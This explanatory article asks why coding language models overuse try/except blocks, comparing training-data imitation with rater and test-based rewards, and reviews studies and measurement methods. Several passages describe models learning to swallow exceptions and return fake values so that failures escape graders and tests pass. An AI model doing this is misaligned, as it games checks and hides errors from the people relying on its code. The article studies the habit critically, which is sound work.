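# Why coding language models overuse try/except: training data or rewards

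## The habit and the explanations offered for it

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, often write code with error handling that the program does not need. In Python, they usually do this with a try/except block that catches an error and returns a default value, such as 0 or an empty list, when the program should have stopped. Many programmers who use these models complain about the habit but disagree about its cause. Some blame the code that a model learns from in the first stage of its training, while others blame the rewards that developers use in later stages.

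Take a shop whose software looks up how many units of an item it has in stock. The function below fails fast, which means that it lets the program stop with a visible error as soon as an assumption breaks:

```python
def get_stock(db, item_id):
    row = db.query_one("SELECT quantity FROM stock WHERE id = ?", item_id)
    return row["quantity"]
```

Here is the same function with error handling of the kind that draws complaints:

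```python
def get_stock(db, item_id):
    try:
        row = db.query_one("SELECT quantity FROM stock WHERE id = ?", item_id)
        return row["quantity"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

While the database is up, the two functions behave identically. Suppose it goes down one night while a scheduled script is ordering stock to bring every item up to 50 units, and the shop has 40 units of some item. The fail-fast function gives the script a connection error, so the script stops without placing the order, and somebody finds the message in the morning. The function with the try/except block returns 0, as it would for a sold-out item, so the script orders 50 units instead of the 10 it needed, and the shop ends up with 90.

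The block also hides programming mistakes. If the column's real name is `qty`, the fail-fast function raises an error the first time it runs, while the one with the block returns 0 for every item until someone notices.

### Exceptions and handlers

An exception is an error signal that stops a program unless some part of the program catches it. When the database software cannot connect, it raises an exception inside `get_stock`. If `get_stock` doesn't catch the exception, the exception passes to the code that called `get_stock`, then to that code's caller, and so on. If nothing catches it, the program ends and prints the chain of calls that led to the failure.

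The handler is the `except` part of the block (`catch` in some other languages). A narrow handler names the kind of exception the programmer expects, as in `except ConnectionError`. A broad handler catches nearly every kind, as in `except Exception`, or every kind, as in a bare `except:`, which even catches the exception Python raises when a user presses Ctrl-C to stop the program.

A swallowed exception is one that a handler catches and hides, as `get_stock` does when it returns 0. Logging a warning first does not help much, because the calling code still receives a number it cannot tell from a real one. A script that lacks a permission can run for half an hour without saving a single record and still finish with the exit code for success.

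Catching an exception is right when the code at that point can do something useful about the failure. A narrow handler might retry a dropped connection. A backup program reading a failing disk should skip a file it cannot read, note the loss and carry on with the rest, since stopping would lose more. Even a broad handler is appropriate at the outermost layer of a web server, where it keeps one bad request from taking down the whole site, provided it records the error and sends the user an error page. A count of all handlers would therefore mix good code with bad, so measuring the habit requires a rule for what is excessive.

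The habit also appears in code without try/except. `row.get("quantity", 0)` returns 0 instead of raising an error when the column is missing. Similarly, code that checks whether an object has an attribute it always has can take the wrong branch without raising an error.

### How developers train a coding model

Each of the usual explanations points to a different stage of training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and code, called the corpus. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given the opening of a Python file, it writes the sort of code that tended to follow such openings in the corpus, whether that code was good or bad.

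In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to imitate example answers. People write some of these answers, and other models write many of them. This stage turns a system that continues files into one that answers requests.

The next stage is preference tuning, in which raters, either people or models, compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to score new answers, then adjust the coding model to produce answers that score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train the coding model directly on the raters' choices.

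The last stage is reinforcement learning with test-based rewards. The model writes a program, and the training system runs it against a set of tests and sets the reward from the results. The reward might be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or it might be the share of tests that pass. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of program that earned more reward.

Commentators often merge preference tuning with test-based training because "reinforcement learning" (RL) can describe both, but the difference is important here. In preference tuning, a rater or a reward model reads the code and can reward an `except` block for looking careful, even if the block never does anything. Test-based training runs the code, so the block affects the reward only if it changes the result. With a working database that holds 40 units, both versions of `get_stock` return 40 and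 earn the same reward. Their results differ only if a test takes the database down, and the reward then depends on whether the test was written to expect an exception or a number.

Real training is less orderly than this sequence. Developers repeat stages and use several graders (whatever scores the output) within one stage. The leading companies also publish little about how they train their models.

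### The complaint

The best-known complaint came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. He wrote on 9 October 2025 that he did not know what the labs were doing to their models during RL, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case" (Karpathy, 2025). He called exceptions a normal part of healthy development and invited readers to sign a mock petition for better rewards. Nearly 7,000 people liked the post.

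He followed it with a picture of how an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, divides *a* by *b*. The function in the picture surrounds one division with warnings and fallback values. If *a* is very large, it returns infinity "just to be sure", even when dividing by *b* would give a number of ordinary size. A model wrote the function as deliberate satire, so it doesn't show what models produce when somebody simply asks for a division.

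The replies to Karpathy's post are better evidence that the habit exists, though they are only impressions. One user described recent models that catch unexpected values and replace them with fake ones so that a function can never fail. Another was pleased with Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a "bonanza of swallowed exceptions" in earlier versions, which suggests that the habit varies from one release to the next. The post itself contains a suspicion about the cause but no data, and it doesn't separate raters from tests, since "RL" covers both.

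Other programmers argue that in RL, a model learns to avoid the failures that a grader can easily detect, such as a crash or a failed test. A lookup that returns 0 when its query fails will pass more tests than one that crashes, but only because the tests don't detect its failures. These programmers expect the habit to last until developers build better training tasks. In the meantime, they give their coding agents standing instructions to fail early and pass errors up to the caller.

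A related argument is based on comparing older and newer models. Asked for a breadth-first search (a method for finding the shortest distance from a set of starting points to every other point in a network), the original GPT-4, from 2023, would write a short, readable function that quite possibly had a bug. Claude Sonnet 3.7 or OpenAI's o3, both from 2025, would write a far longer one that almost certainly worked. The longer version checks that the network is not empty, that each starting point exists and that each neighbour is valid. It also includes a branch for correcting distances, which a breadth-first search never gets wrong. The proposed reason is that developers tuned GPT-4 to please human raters, while the newer models had to produce code that ran correctly at the first attempt, so a bug would lose them the reward and a redundant check would barely affect it.

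The comparison doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The functions are sketches of each model's style, and the models differ in more than rewards, including their corpus and example answers. The long function also contains no try/except. Its extra length comes from checks, early returns, a long description at the top and a comment on nearly every step. Comments don't help code pass tests, so if one cause produced the whole style, it was probably something that reads the code. But some users noticed that o3 left comments out and sometimes deleted existing ones, so comments and defensive checks may well have separate origins.

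### Rules in the companies' own prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules against the habit into the prompts they recommend. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide to one of its coding models, includes a full system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before each user's request. Under "tight error handling", OpenAI tells the model not to add "broad try/catch blocks or success-shaped fallbacks" and to surface errors. It also forbids returning early on invalid input without a log entry or other notice.

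Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's reference page for its current models in December 2026, has an equivalent sample rule under "Defensive coding". It tells the model not to add error handling, fallbacks or validation "for scenarios that can't happen", to trust internal code, and to validate only at the edges of the system, where data arrives from users or outside services. Anthropic offers the rule as a remedy for overengineering in two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and advises readers to test such model-specific advice before applying it to another model.

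Anthropic's rule prohibits needless error handling, while OpenAI's prohibits hiding errors. In `get_stock`, OpenAI's rule plainly forbids the silent 0, but Anthropic's does not clearly forbid a handler, because a database can go down. If the database instead guaranteed a quantity for every item, and a model added a check that raised a clear error when the quantity was missing, Anthropic's rule would forbid the check as needless. OpenAI's rule would allow it because it hides nothing. People who complain about "too much try/except" usually don't distinguish between these two faults.

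The later guides are not clear evidence that the habit has gone away. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar reported that the company had removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measured loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic replaced many fixed rules with reliance on the model's own judgement. Earlier versions of the prompt included the rule against needless error handling, which appears almost word for word in two copies posted online, *Claude Code System Prompt* and *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*. But the post's example of a discarded rule concerns code comments, and the post does not mention error handling.

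Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* still included the same rule in August 2026, after Shihipar's post. It offered the rule as a way to prevent unrequested tidying at higher effort settings, where the model deliberates longer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* has advice on keeping to the scope of a task but no rule about error handling.

OpenAI's recent guides have no such rule either. The coding advice in *Using GPT-6* is about how much testing a change needs, and the sample coding prompt in *Using GPT-6.2* covers reuse of existing code, new tests, readability and needless abstraction. OpenAI describes its examples as responses to behaviour it has seen in these models, so the omission may mean that swallowed exceptions have become a smaller problem. This is weak evidence, because these guides are short lists of tips, while the GPT-5.3-Codex guide prints an entire prompt.

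All of this is little evidence about the cause, because a company would write the same rule whether the habit came from old tutorials or from recent rewards. The closest thing to a hint is a separate warning from Anthropic that Claude can focus too much on making tests pass, at the expense of a general solution, but the remedy it gives is for hard-coded answers and workarounds and doesn't mention exceptions. The guides do matter for measurement, because a model running under one of these prompts is instructed to avoid the habit being measured. A test of what training produced therefore has to leave those instructions out.

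### Four explanations and what they predict

The habit has four candidate causes, one for each stage of training. The table gives invented figures for the share of a model's functions that contain a needless broad handler. Each row shows the figures if one cause alone produced the habit, and each column is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in training.

| Sole cause | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After test-based rewards |
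|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the corpus | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Imitation of example answers | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Raters' preferences | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Test-based rewards | 5% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

All four histories end at 20%, so counting handlers in a finished model cannot distinguish them. The explanations differ in their other predictions.

If models are imitating their training data, the habit should vary with the surrounding code. Beginners often silence errors they do not understand, and tutorials and interview answers handle cases that working code never meets. A base model should write more broad exception handlers after an opening that looks like a beginner's script than after one that looks like a well-kept library, at roughly the rates found in each kind of file. A model trained without the beginner scripts, tutorials and interview answers should have less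 of the habit from the start.

Example answers could contain more try/except blocks than the corpus does, because whoever writes them is trying to look thorough. If so, the habit should be stronger when the model answers a request than when it completes a half-written file. A new model trained on an older model's answers should also learn the habit, even if the new model was never trained with rewards.

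If raters' preferences explain the habit, raters shown two programs that behave identically, one with a needless handler, should choose the one with the handler more often than not. A reward model trained on their choices should also score that program higher. Other visible signs of care, such as comments and friendly error messages, should increase at the same stage of training as the handlers. The preference should be weaker among raters who have to run the code or maintain it afterwards.

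If test-based rewards cause the habit, how the code looks should have no effect. The habit should grow fastest on tasks where swallowing an exception turns a failed test into a passed one, and comments should not increase with it. Someone replying to Karpathy observed that exceptions are the easiest thing to test. If developers added tests that fail unless `get_stock` raises an error when the database is down, a model in training would lose reward for returning 0, and the habit should weaken.

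The four probably combine to some extent. A real model might go from 5% to 8%, then 12%, then 20%, with each stage adding a little. The stages also depend on one another. Rewards can only strengthen something the model already writes now and then, so the corpus or the example answers may supply the broad handler that raters or tests later reward.

People also publish code that models write, and some of it enters the pretraining data for the next generation of models. A habit that began with rewards in 2024 could therefore appear in a 2026 base model before that model has received any reward. An investigator who looked only at the newer model would find the habit after pretraining and blame human programmers for it.

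## Deciding when error handling is excessive, and counting it

One rule is that a program needs an exception handler wherever a failure can really happen and handling it there would leave things better than passing the exception to the calling code. Overuse means writing handlers that fail this test, and underuse means leaving out handlers that would pass it. The block that lets a backup program skip an unreadable file passes. The block that makes `get_stock` return 0 fails, even though databases do go down, because an order based on a false 0 is worse than no order.

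### Two rates in place of one count

In a hypothetical set of 200 functions, 50 need an error handler. A model writes 80 handlers, at most one per function, and 30 of them are in functions that need one.

| | Model writes a handler | Model writes none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function needs a handler | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Function needs none | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The model wrote 80 handlers, of which the code needed 30, or 37.5%. The code needed 50 handlers in total, so the model wrote 60% of the necessary ones. It both overuses and underuses error handling, with 50 needless handlers and 20 missing ones. Comparing only the totals, 80 written and 50 needed, suggests simple excess and doesn't show the 20 unprotected functions. The totals can match even when most handlers are misplaced. If a model wrote exactly 50 handlers but put only 10 of them in the right functions,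 both rates would be 20%.

The 37.5% depends on the tasks as well as on the model. Suppose only 20 of the 200 functions needed a handler, and the model still added one to 60% of those and to a third of the rest. It would write 12 needed handlers and 60 needless ones, so the share of handlers that were needed would drop to 16.7%. Someone comparing two models on different tasks could wrongly conclude from such a drop that one model overuses handlers more. The share of functions that get a handler without needing one is 33.3% in both cases, so it is the safer figure for comparisons across sets of tasks.

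### Finding the handlers and judging them

The first step in counting exception handlers is to parse the code with `ast`, a module in Python's standard library that turns source code into a tree where every handler is a separate node. A text search for "except" would also pick up comments and error messages.

The next step is to sort the handlers by what they catch and, separately, by what they do. Pylint, a program that checks Python code for common faults, does part of this. Its `bare-except` rule covers `except:` with no exception type, and its `broad-exception-caught` rule covers `except Exception`. Neither rule warns if the handler then raises an exception.

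| Handler | Catches | Swallows the exception | Pylint warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `except Exception: return 0` | nearly everything | yes | yes |
| `except ConnectionError: return 0` | one kind | yes | no |
| `except Exception: log_error(); raise` | nearly everything | no | no |
| `except ConnectionError: retry()` | one kind | no | no |

Pylint misses the narrow handler that returns 0, which would cause the same bad order as the broad one. It also warns about the broad handler at the outermost layer of a web server, even though a broad handler belongs there. The warnings are useful for a quick first sort, but an investigator still has to check whether each handler swallows errors and whether it is needed.

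Fault injection can show whether the code needed a handler. The investigator replaces the call inside the block with a stand-in that raises an exception, runs the program with and without the handler, and compares the outcomes. When the test simulates a database failure in `get_stock`, the script places the oversized order with the handler and stops without it. When one file in a backup of 1,000 is unreadable, the program saves the other 999 with the handler and stops at the bad file without it. A handler is needless if it surrounds an operation that cannot fail in practice, such as adding two integers that the program has just created, because there is no realistic fault to inject. Running the same test on functions without handlers finds where one is missing. People have to decide beforehand which faults are realistic and which outcome is better, and they will sometimes disagree about more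 complex programs.

A comparison between models and people also has to match the tasks and allow for length. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) found that human-written Python functions averaged 12.8 lines, while models' functions for the same descriptions averaged 6.6. If both wrote 10 handlers per 100 functions, people would have 7.8 handlers per 1,000 lines and models 15.2, almost twice as many. Neither the rate per function nor the rate per line is right for every purpose, since a longer function often does more things that can fail, so it is best to report both.

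The number of functions sampled also affects the precision of the estimate. If a model adds needless handlers at a true rate of 5%, a sample of 150 functions gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, too wide to tell 5% from 8%. With 1,500 functions, the margin is about 1.1 points.

### Comparing rates on the log-odds scale

Changes in rates near 0% or 100% are hard to compare with changes in rates near 50%, because a rise of one percentage point doubles a rate of 1% but barely changes a rate of 50%. Log-odds put these changes on a common scale. The log-odds of a rate *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is −4.60 for 1%, −3.89 for 2%, 0 for 50% and 0.04 for 51%. In log-odds, going from 1% to 2% is therefore a rise of 0.70, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%. A rate of 50% would have to reach about 67% for its log-odds to rise by 0.70.

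The choice of scale matters when a stage of training acts on tasks with different starting rates. Suppose preference tuning raises the rate of needless handlers from 5% to 20% in short functions and from 30% to 67% in scripts that read files. The effect is larger for scripts in percentage points (37 against 15) but larger for short functions as a ratio (4 times against 2.2). In log-odds, both rates rise by about 1.56, which is consistent with tuning having the same effect on both kinds of task. Real causes may not add up this neatly in log-odds, but assuming they do is a better starting point than using percentage points.

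A rate of exactly 0 has no log-odds, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. The usual fix is to add one half to both the number of functions with a handler and the number without. A model with no handlers in 150 functions then has log-odds of −5.71.

### People and models on the same tasks

Improta and colleagues made the largest matched comparison of human and model code. They took 787,562 human-written functions from public repositories and had models write their own versions from the functions' descriptions. The exception results cover only Python and Java because the third language, C, has no exceptions. For both languages, the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 2023 model behind ChatGPT, and two open models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder.

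For Java, the study used PMD, a checker with a rule against catching generic exceptions. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, an earlier version of the same study, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) report 9,749 such catches in 221,795 human-written functions, or 4.4 per 100. Catching generic exceptions was the fifth most common fault in the human code, but it was not in the top five for any model. Each model's rate can therefore be no higher than that of its own fifth most common fault, which is about 3.2 per 100 functions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.7 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 4.1 for DeepSeek-Coder.

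So people caught generic exceptions more often per function than any of the three models. It is unclear whether they also did so per line. The human functions work out to 3.1 such catches per 1,000 lines. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate is at most about 3.5, which could put it slightly above the human rate because its functions were shorter, but it could also be below.

DeepSeek-Coder did not stand out for catching generic exceptions, but it may still have swallowed more exceptions than people did. Another PMD rule flags calls to `printStackTrace`, which Java programmers usually put in a handler that prints the error and carries on, often swallowing it. DeepSeek-Coder made about 14,000 of these calls, or 6.3 per 100 functions, compared with at most 4.4 per 100 for people. Its true rates are also somewhat higher than the reported ones, because 15.5% of its Java answers were empty or invalid and had little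 or nothing for PMD to flag.

The models in this study were given only a description and the first line of each function, not the surrounding program. Improta and colleagues suggest that the models' functions are shorter partly because they leave out error handling and edge cases. A human author who knew which calls had failed before would have had reasons to add a handler, but the prompts did not include that history.

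Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, came closer to measuring the two rates. They gave 230 Java tasks from real projects to four small versions of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, each with at most 7 billion parameters. Try-catch blocks appeared in 1–3% of the models' functions and 2–3% of the human ones. Where the human author had used try-catch, the models also used it in 25% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. If the human code is taken as the standard of need, this is the share of needed handlers that each model wrote. However, the percentages imply only four or five human functions with a try-catch in each comparison, so 80% means four out of five. The best model wrote about five try-catch functions in all, four of them where the human author had also used one. These results show no sign of overuse, though the numbers are tiny.

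The larger gap was in ordinary checks, such as testing whether a value is missing before using it. By Li and colleagues' index, 43.1% of the generated functions were less robust than the human versions, and missing checks made up about 90% of the problems they found by hand. But counting falls short because it ignores whether the checks are useful. Their index is the model's number of checks divided by the human author's, minus 1. If the human author wrote two checks and the model dropped both but added three pointless ones, the function would score +0.5, which means "more robust".

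Li and colleagues then changed how the models chose tokens so that they wrote `if` more often. One of the Qwen models went from 1.97 to 5.40 conditions per function, compared with 2.03 in human code, and the share of tasks it solved fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. Every added condition raises the index, so a remedy for too few checks can score as an improvement even when it produces far too many.

### How prompts and definitions change the count

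In 2023, researchers worried more about too little error handling than too much. In *From Misuse to Mastery*, Ren, Ye and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 92 Java tasks from a tutorial site, chosen because exceptions could occur in them. Two reviewers gave each program one label: 81 had incomplete exception handling, 4 had incorrect handling, 5 abused try-catch and 2 were good.

Not all of the 81 programs labeled incomplete lacked a needed handler. In one example from the paper, ChatGPT called a Java method that fetches an item from a list without first checking that the position existed. Java raises an exception when the position doesn't exist, so the program already fails fast, but the reviewers labeled it incomplete because they wanted an explicit check. They also ranked the labels, so they counted a program with both a missing check and a pointless try-catch only as incomplete, and the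 5 cases of abuse may be an undercount.

Ren and colleagues next tried adding different instructions to the request:

| Instruction | Incomplete | Incorrect | Abuse of try-catch | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Pay attention to potential exceptions | 35 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Pay attention to a named exception | 4 | 0 | 41 | 47 |
| Check for the condition that causes it | 3 | 0 | 0 | 89 |

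Naming the exception in the prompt without saying what causes it raised abuse from 5 programs to 41. Some of that rise may come from the ranking, since a program no longer counted as incomplete can then be counted as abuse. Even so, one sentence in the prompt reduced the same model's count from 41 to zero. A study of the effects of training therefore has to keep the prompt wording fixed. If the prompt asks the model to "handle errors", the results reflect how it follows instructions as much as what it does by default.

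Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, sent the same 150 requests for construction-safety calculators to three models, with the same system prompt. GPT-4o-Mini included error handling in 3.3% of its Python scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 21.3% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 23.3%. In log-odds (−3.37, −1.31 and −1.19), the gap between GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini is about 18 times the gap between Gemini and Claude. Because the requests were identical, a difference this large must come from the models themselves, but the study gives no way to tell which part of their development produced it.

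Uddin treats error handling as good practice and its absence as a weakness. But his system prompt told the models to write missing values directly into the script and not to ask the user for input. A calculator that runs on numbers already in its own code has little bad data to catch, so many of these handlers could well have been unnecessary. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each script had error handling, but the study did not test whether the script needed it. Claude 3.5 Haiku might therefore be the most careful of the three models or the one most inclined to add error handling regardless of need.

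### Newer models in real projects

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, studied code that developers had accepted into real projects. They collected 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public repositories, each labeled as involving GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. They ran checkers (Pylint for Python) on each file before and after the commit, and counted a problem as introduced if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

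The commits introduced 484,366 problems, of which 41,374 (8.5%) were broad exception handlers. No other rule had a higher count. For example, in ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote code that loaded a data file in a `try` block followed by a bare `except:` that did nothing. The project fixed it within hours. All the broad handlers counted were in Python, where they made up 14.9% of problems. A JavaScript catch block cannot name the kind of exception it expects, so there is no narrow form to compare it with.

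The 8.5% is a share of the problems the checkers found, not of handlers or commits, so it depends on what else the checkers look for. If Liu and colleagues had switched off the rule against unused arguments, which found 24,357 cases, the share would have risen to 9.0% with no change in any handler. They did not count narrow handlers or test whether the broad ones were useful, so neither of the two rates can be calculated from their results.

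The study has no human rate for comparison either. Liu and colleagues decided against one because developers often use AI without labelling it, so a set of supposedly human commits would include AI code. The 41,374 broad handlers could therefore be more or fewer than people would have written in the same places. The AI commits also removed slightly more maintainability problems than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but those totals cover all maintainability problems and don't show how many broad handlers the commits removed.

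In another study, exception-handling problems look extremely rare or fairly common depending on the category. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models solve 4,442 Java tasks and checked the results with SonarQube, a tool made by their employer, Sonar. Exception handling accounted for only 0.02–0.08% of "code smells", the tool's term for maintainability problems, but 12–17% of bugs. For Claude Sonnet 4, that is about 3 of 6,661 code smells and about 71 bugs. These bugs include opposite faults, since some are broad handlers that do nothing useful and others are exceptions that the code ignores altogether.

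### Whether the habit grew between 2023 and 2026

In order of date, these studies seem to show a swing from too little error handling to too much. Incomplete handling dominated in 2023, small models from 2024 mostly lacked checks, and by 2026 broad handlers were the most common problem in AI-written commits. Karpathy's complaint of October 2025 would fit that story. But each study counted something different:

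| Study | Models | What it counted | Human rate for the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | ChatGPT, 2023 | Programs, by their highest-ranked fault | No |
| Li and colleagues | Four small open models, 2024 | Functions with a try-catch, and missing checks | Yes |
| Improta and colleagues | Mostly 2023–2024 models | Warnings per function | Yes |
| Sabra and colleagues | Five models, up to Claude Sonnet 4 | Exception faults as a share of bugs and smells | No |
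| Uddin | Three small commercial models | Scripts with any error handling | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Coding assistants, mostly from mid-2025 on | Broad handlers as a share of all problems | No |

The tasks also changed. The early studies used single functions or tutorial exercises, where little can fail. The commits come from whole programs that read files and call other services, where people also write more handlers. The same model could therefore produce more handlers in the commits than in the exercises.

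Sabra and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, using the same tasks and the same tool. Their percentages work out to about 59 exception-handling bugs for the older model and 71 for the newer. The newer model also wrote more code, so the rate per 1,000 lines barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.19. But the two models came out only months apart in 2025, and the bug category includes both missing handlers and useless ones, so it could hide a shift from one to the other.

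The habit may have grown, then, but these counts don't show that it has. They also don't show that current models overuse handlers more than people do, because the two studies that included a human rate used older or smaller models. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder are open models, so an investigator could still run them and current models on the same tasks, with the same neutral prompt, and inject the same faults into both sets of programs. If the habit has grown, the newer models should add handlers to a larger share of the functions that need none. If they have only become more thorough, that share should stay level while they write more of the needed handlers.

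## Checking how common the pattern is in training code

If models learned to overuse try/except by imitating their training code, people must have written needless broad handlers in that code. Where the handlers appear matters as much as how many there are, because a base model predicts each token from the text before it.

### Average rates and context

Suppose a corpus contains three kinds of code, with these invented rates:

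| Kind of code | Share of the corpus | Functions with a needless broad handler |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | 85% | 2% |
| Tutorials | 10% | 20% |
| Web services | 5% | 40% |

The average rate is 0.85 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% + 0.05 × 40%, or 5.7%. A base model that imitated this corpus perfectly would write handlers at that rate only if its prompts came in the same proportions. For a single prompt, the expected rate is

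P(handler | prompt) = Σ P(kind | prompt) × P(handler | kind),

where the sum runs over the three kinds of code. Take a prompt that reads like a programming lesson, so that the text after it is 80% likely to be tutorial code, 10% library code and 10% web-service code. The model should then write a needless handler 20.2% of the time. For a half-written file from a production web service (90% web service, 10% library), the rate is 36.2%.

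So a model trained on a corpus that averages 5.7% can add needless handlers to 20.2% of its functions, even without rewards. An investigator who compared the two figures would wrongly attribute the difference to later training. This mistake is easy to make because people's requests to a chatbot probably resemble exercises more than code from the middle of a library.

Sampling settings can also distort the comparison. Developers often run models at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens. If writing a handler depended on a single choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would double the log-odds, turning a rate of 20% into 5.9% and 60% into 69%. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the more likely token, so the rates would become 0% and 100%. A test of imitation should therefore use a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

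The investigator takes files the base model has never seen, cuts each one off at the start of a function body, and lets the model continue. They then compare how often the model and the human authors write exception handlers, separately for each kind of file. If the model is only imitating its training data, the two rates should roughly match for every kind of file.

The benchmark *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (2024) is a partial version of this test. It scored two models with 7 billion parameters on their tendency to produce 13 code smells, and catching broad exceptions was among the top five for both. But it tested this smell only on snippets where somebody had already written a broad handler, so a model would score high whether it had learned when people write them or simply wrote them everywhere. Telling these apart requires snippets where the author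 wrote a narrow handler or none.

### Exception handling in human code

The rate of try blocks in human-written code varies widely between projects. *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis* (De Pádua and Shang, 2017) reports 10,110 try blocks in about 230,000 methods from 16 public Java and C# projects, or 4.4 per 100 methods. The rate was about 0.1 per 100 in a library for calling Google's services and about 13 per 100 in Hadoop HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines. Disks and connections fail routinely in such a system, so its high rate need not be excessive.

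In the same 16 projects, broad handlers were much more common in C# than in Java. *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, also published by de Pádua and Shang in 2017, reports that the median share of broad handlers was 17.6% in the Java projects and about three quarters in the C# ones. The lowest share in any C# project (45%) was above the highest in any Java project (34%). De Pádua and Shang suggest that the languages' rules explain this. Java requires programmers either to catch certain exceptions or to declare that a method can raise them, and popular Java editors suggest the specific exception to catch. C# has no such requirement. A model that imitates its training code well should therefore write broad handlers more often in C# than in Java, and an average over both languages would not describe either accurately.

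Programmers can swallow many exceptions while writing few broad handlers. In Eclipse JDT Core, a set of tools for working with Java code, only 3.1% of the 1,655 handlers were broad, but 31.2% were empty. That is about 52 broad handlers and 517 empty ones, so at least 465 handlers caught a specific exception and did nothing. A model trained on this project could learn to swallow exceptions without writing the broad handlers that Pylint looks for.

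Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2020) ran Pylint on 1,048 Python data-science projects and 1,099 other Python projects for *A large-scale comparative analysis of Coding Standard conformance*. The data-science projects averaged 3 broad-handler warnings per 10,000 non-blank lines, and the others averaged 13. The median was zero in both groups, so a minority of projects accounted for most of the warnings. Simmons and colleagues point out that data scientists may simply write fewer handlers of any kind.

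These averages can't be used directly as corpus rates, because they give every project equal weight, while a large project contributes more code to pretraining than a small one. Suppose one project has 10 broad handlers in 1,000 lines and another has 10 in 99,000 lines. The average of the two projects' rates is about 50 per 10,000 lines, but a corpus made of both has only 2 per 10,000.

A newer study allows a rough comparison with AI-written code. In *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics*, Agh, Cimendag and Wagner (2026) ran Pylint on 279 machine-learning projects downloaded in November 2025. Their list of the 20 most frequent warnings, which excluded style, documentation and imports, included unused arguments but not broad handlers. In the AI-assisted commits that Liu and colleagues checked with Pylint, broad handlers were much more common than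 unused arguments.

The reversal could mean that models write more broad handlers than people do. But the commits came from many kinds of software, and machine-learning projects contain unusually few broad handlers if they resemble the data-science projects of 2020.

A high rate of exceptions is also different from a high rate of handlers. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, ran the test suites of 25 Python systems and recorded every exception, including those the program caught before they reached the test. Of 5,372 methods that ran, 1,150 (21.4%) raised at least one exception. This does not mean that all of those methods need a handler, because tests trigger failures on purpose and raising an exception is often the right response. Python's calendar library, for example, raises one when a caller asks for a month outside 1 to 12.

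Hora and Fraser also found code in which an exception is part of normal operation. Flask, a web framework, has a function that checks whether one file path lies inside another. It tries to convert the first path to one relative to the second and returns `False` if Python raises a `ValueError`, which happened in 441 of 448 calls. The handler catches only that exception and returns the correct answer. Training on many such functions would teach a model to use try/except often, but it would produce the habit programmers complain about only if the model applied the pattern to the wrong problems.

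### Making a count for a training corpus

*Clean Code, Better Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than these project studies to counting the pattern in training data. The researchers ran SonarQube on 450,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a dataset used to train several code models. They found 2,446 nested blocks containing only `pass`, which does nothing in Python, or about 0.5 per 100 functions. When three models each wrote 1,000 functions from CodeSearchNet descriptions, they produced six such blocks in total, or 0.2 per 100. This gives no sign that the models exaggerated the pattern. However, the category is described as covering empty branches and loops as well as empty handlers, and it leaves out handlers that return 0.

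The Stack v2 is a better target because it is large, open and used for pretraining. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), it contains about 900 billion tokens, mostly from an archive of public source code, with additions such as GitHub discussions and notebooks. No one seems to have published a count of the Python exception handlers in it.

Existing tools are enough to measure how common the pattern is in training code. For *CATCHALL*, Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) extracted 120,000 try-catch blocks from 3,200 Android projects with Tree-sitter, a parser that works for many programming languages. They wanted examples of handlers, so their collection doesn't provide a rate. To calculate one, an investigator must also count the functions without handlers, then judge whether the handlers in a sample are needed, using the rules already described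 for model output.

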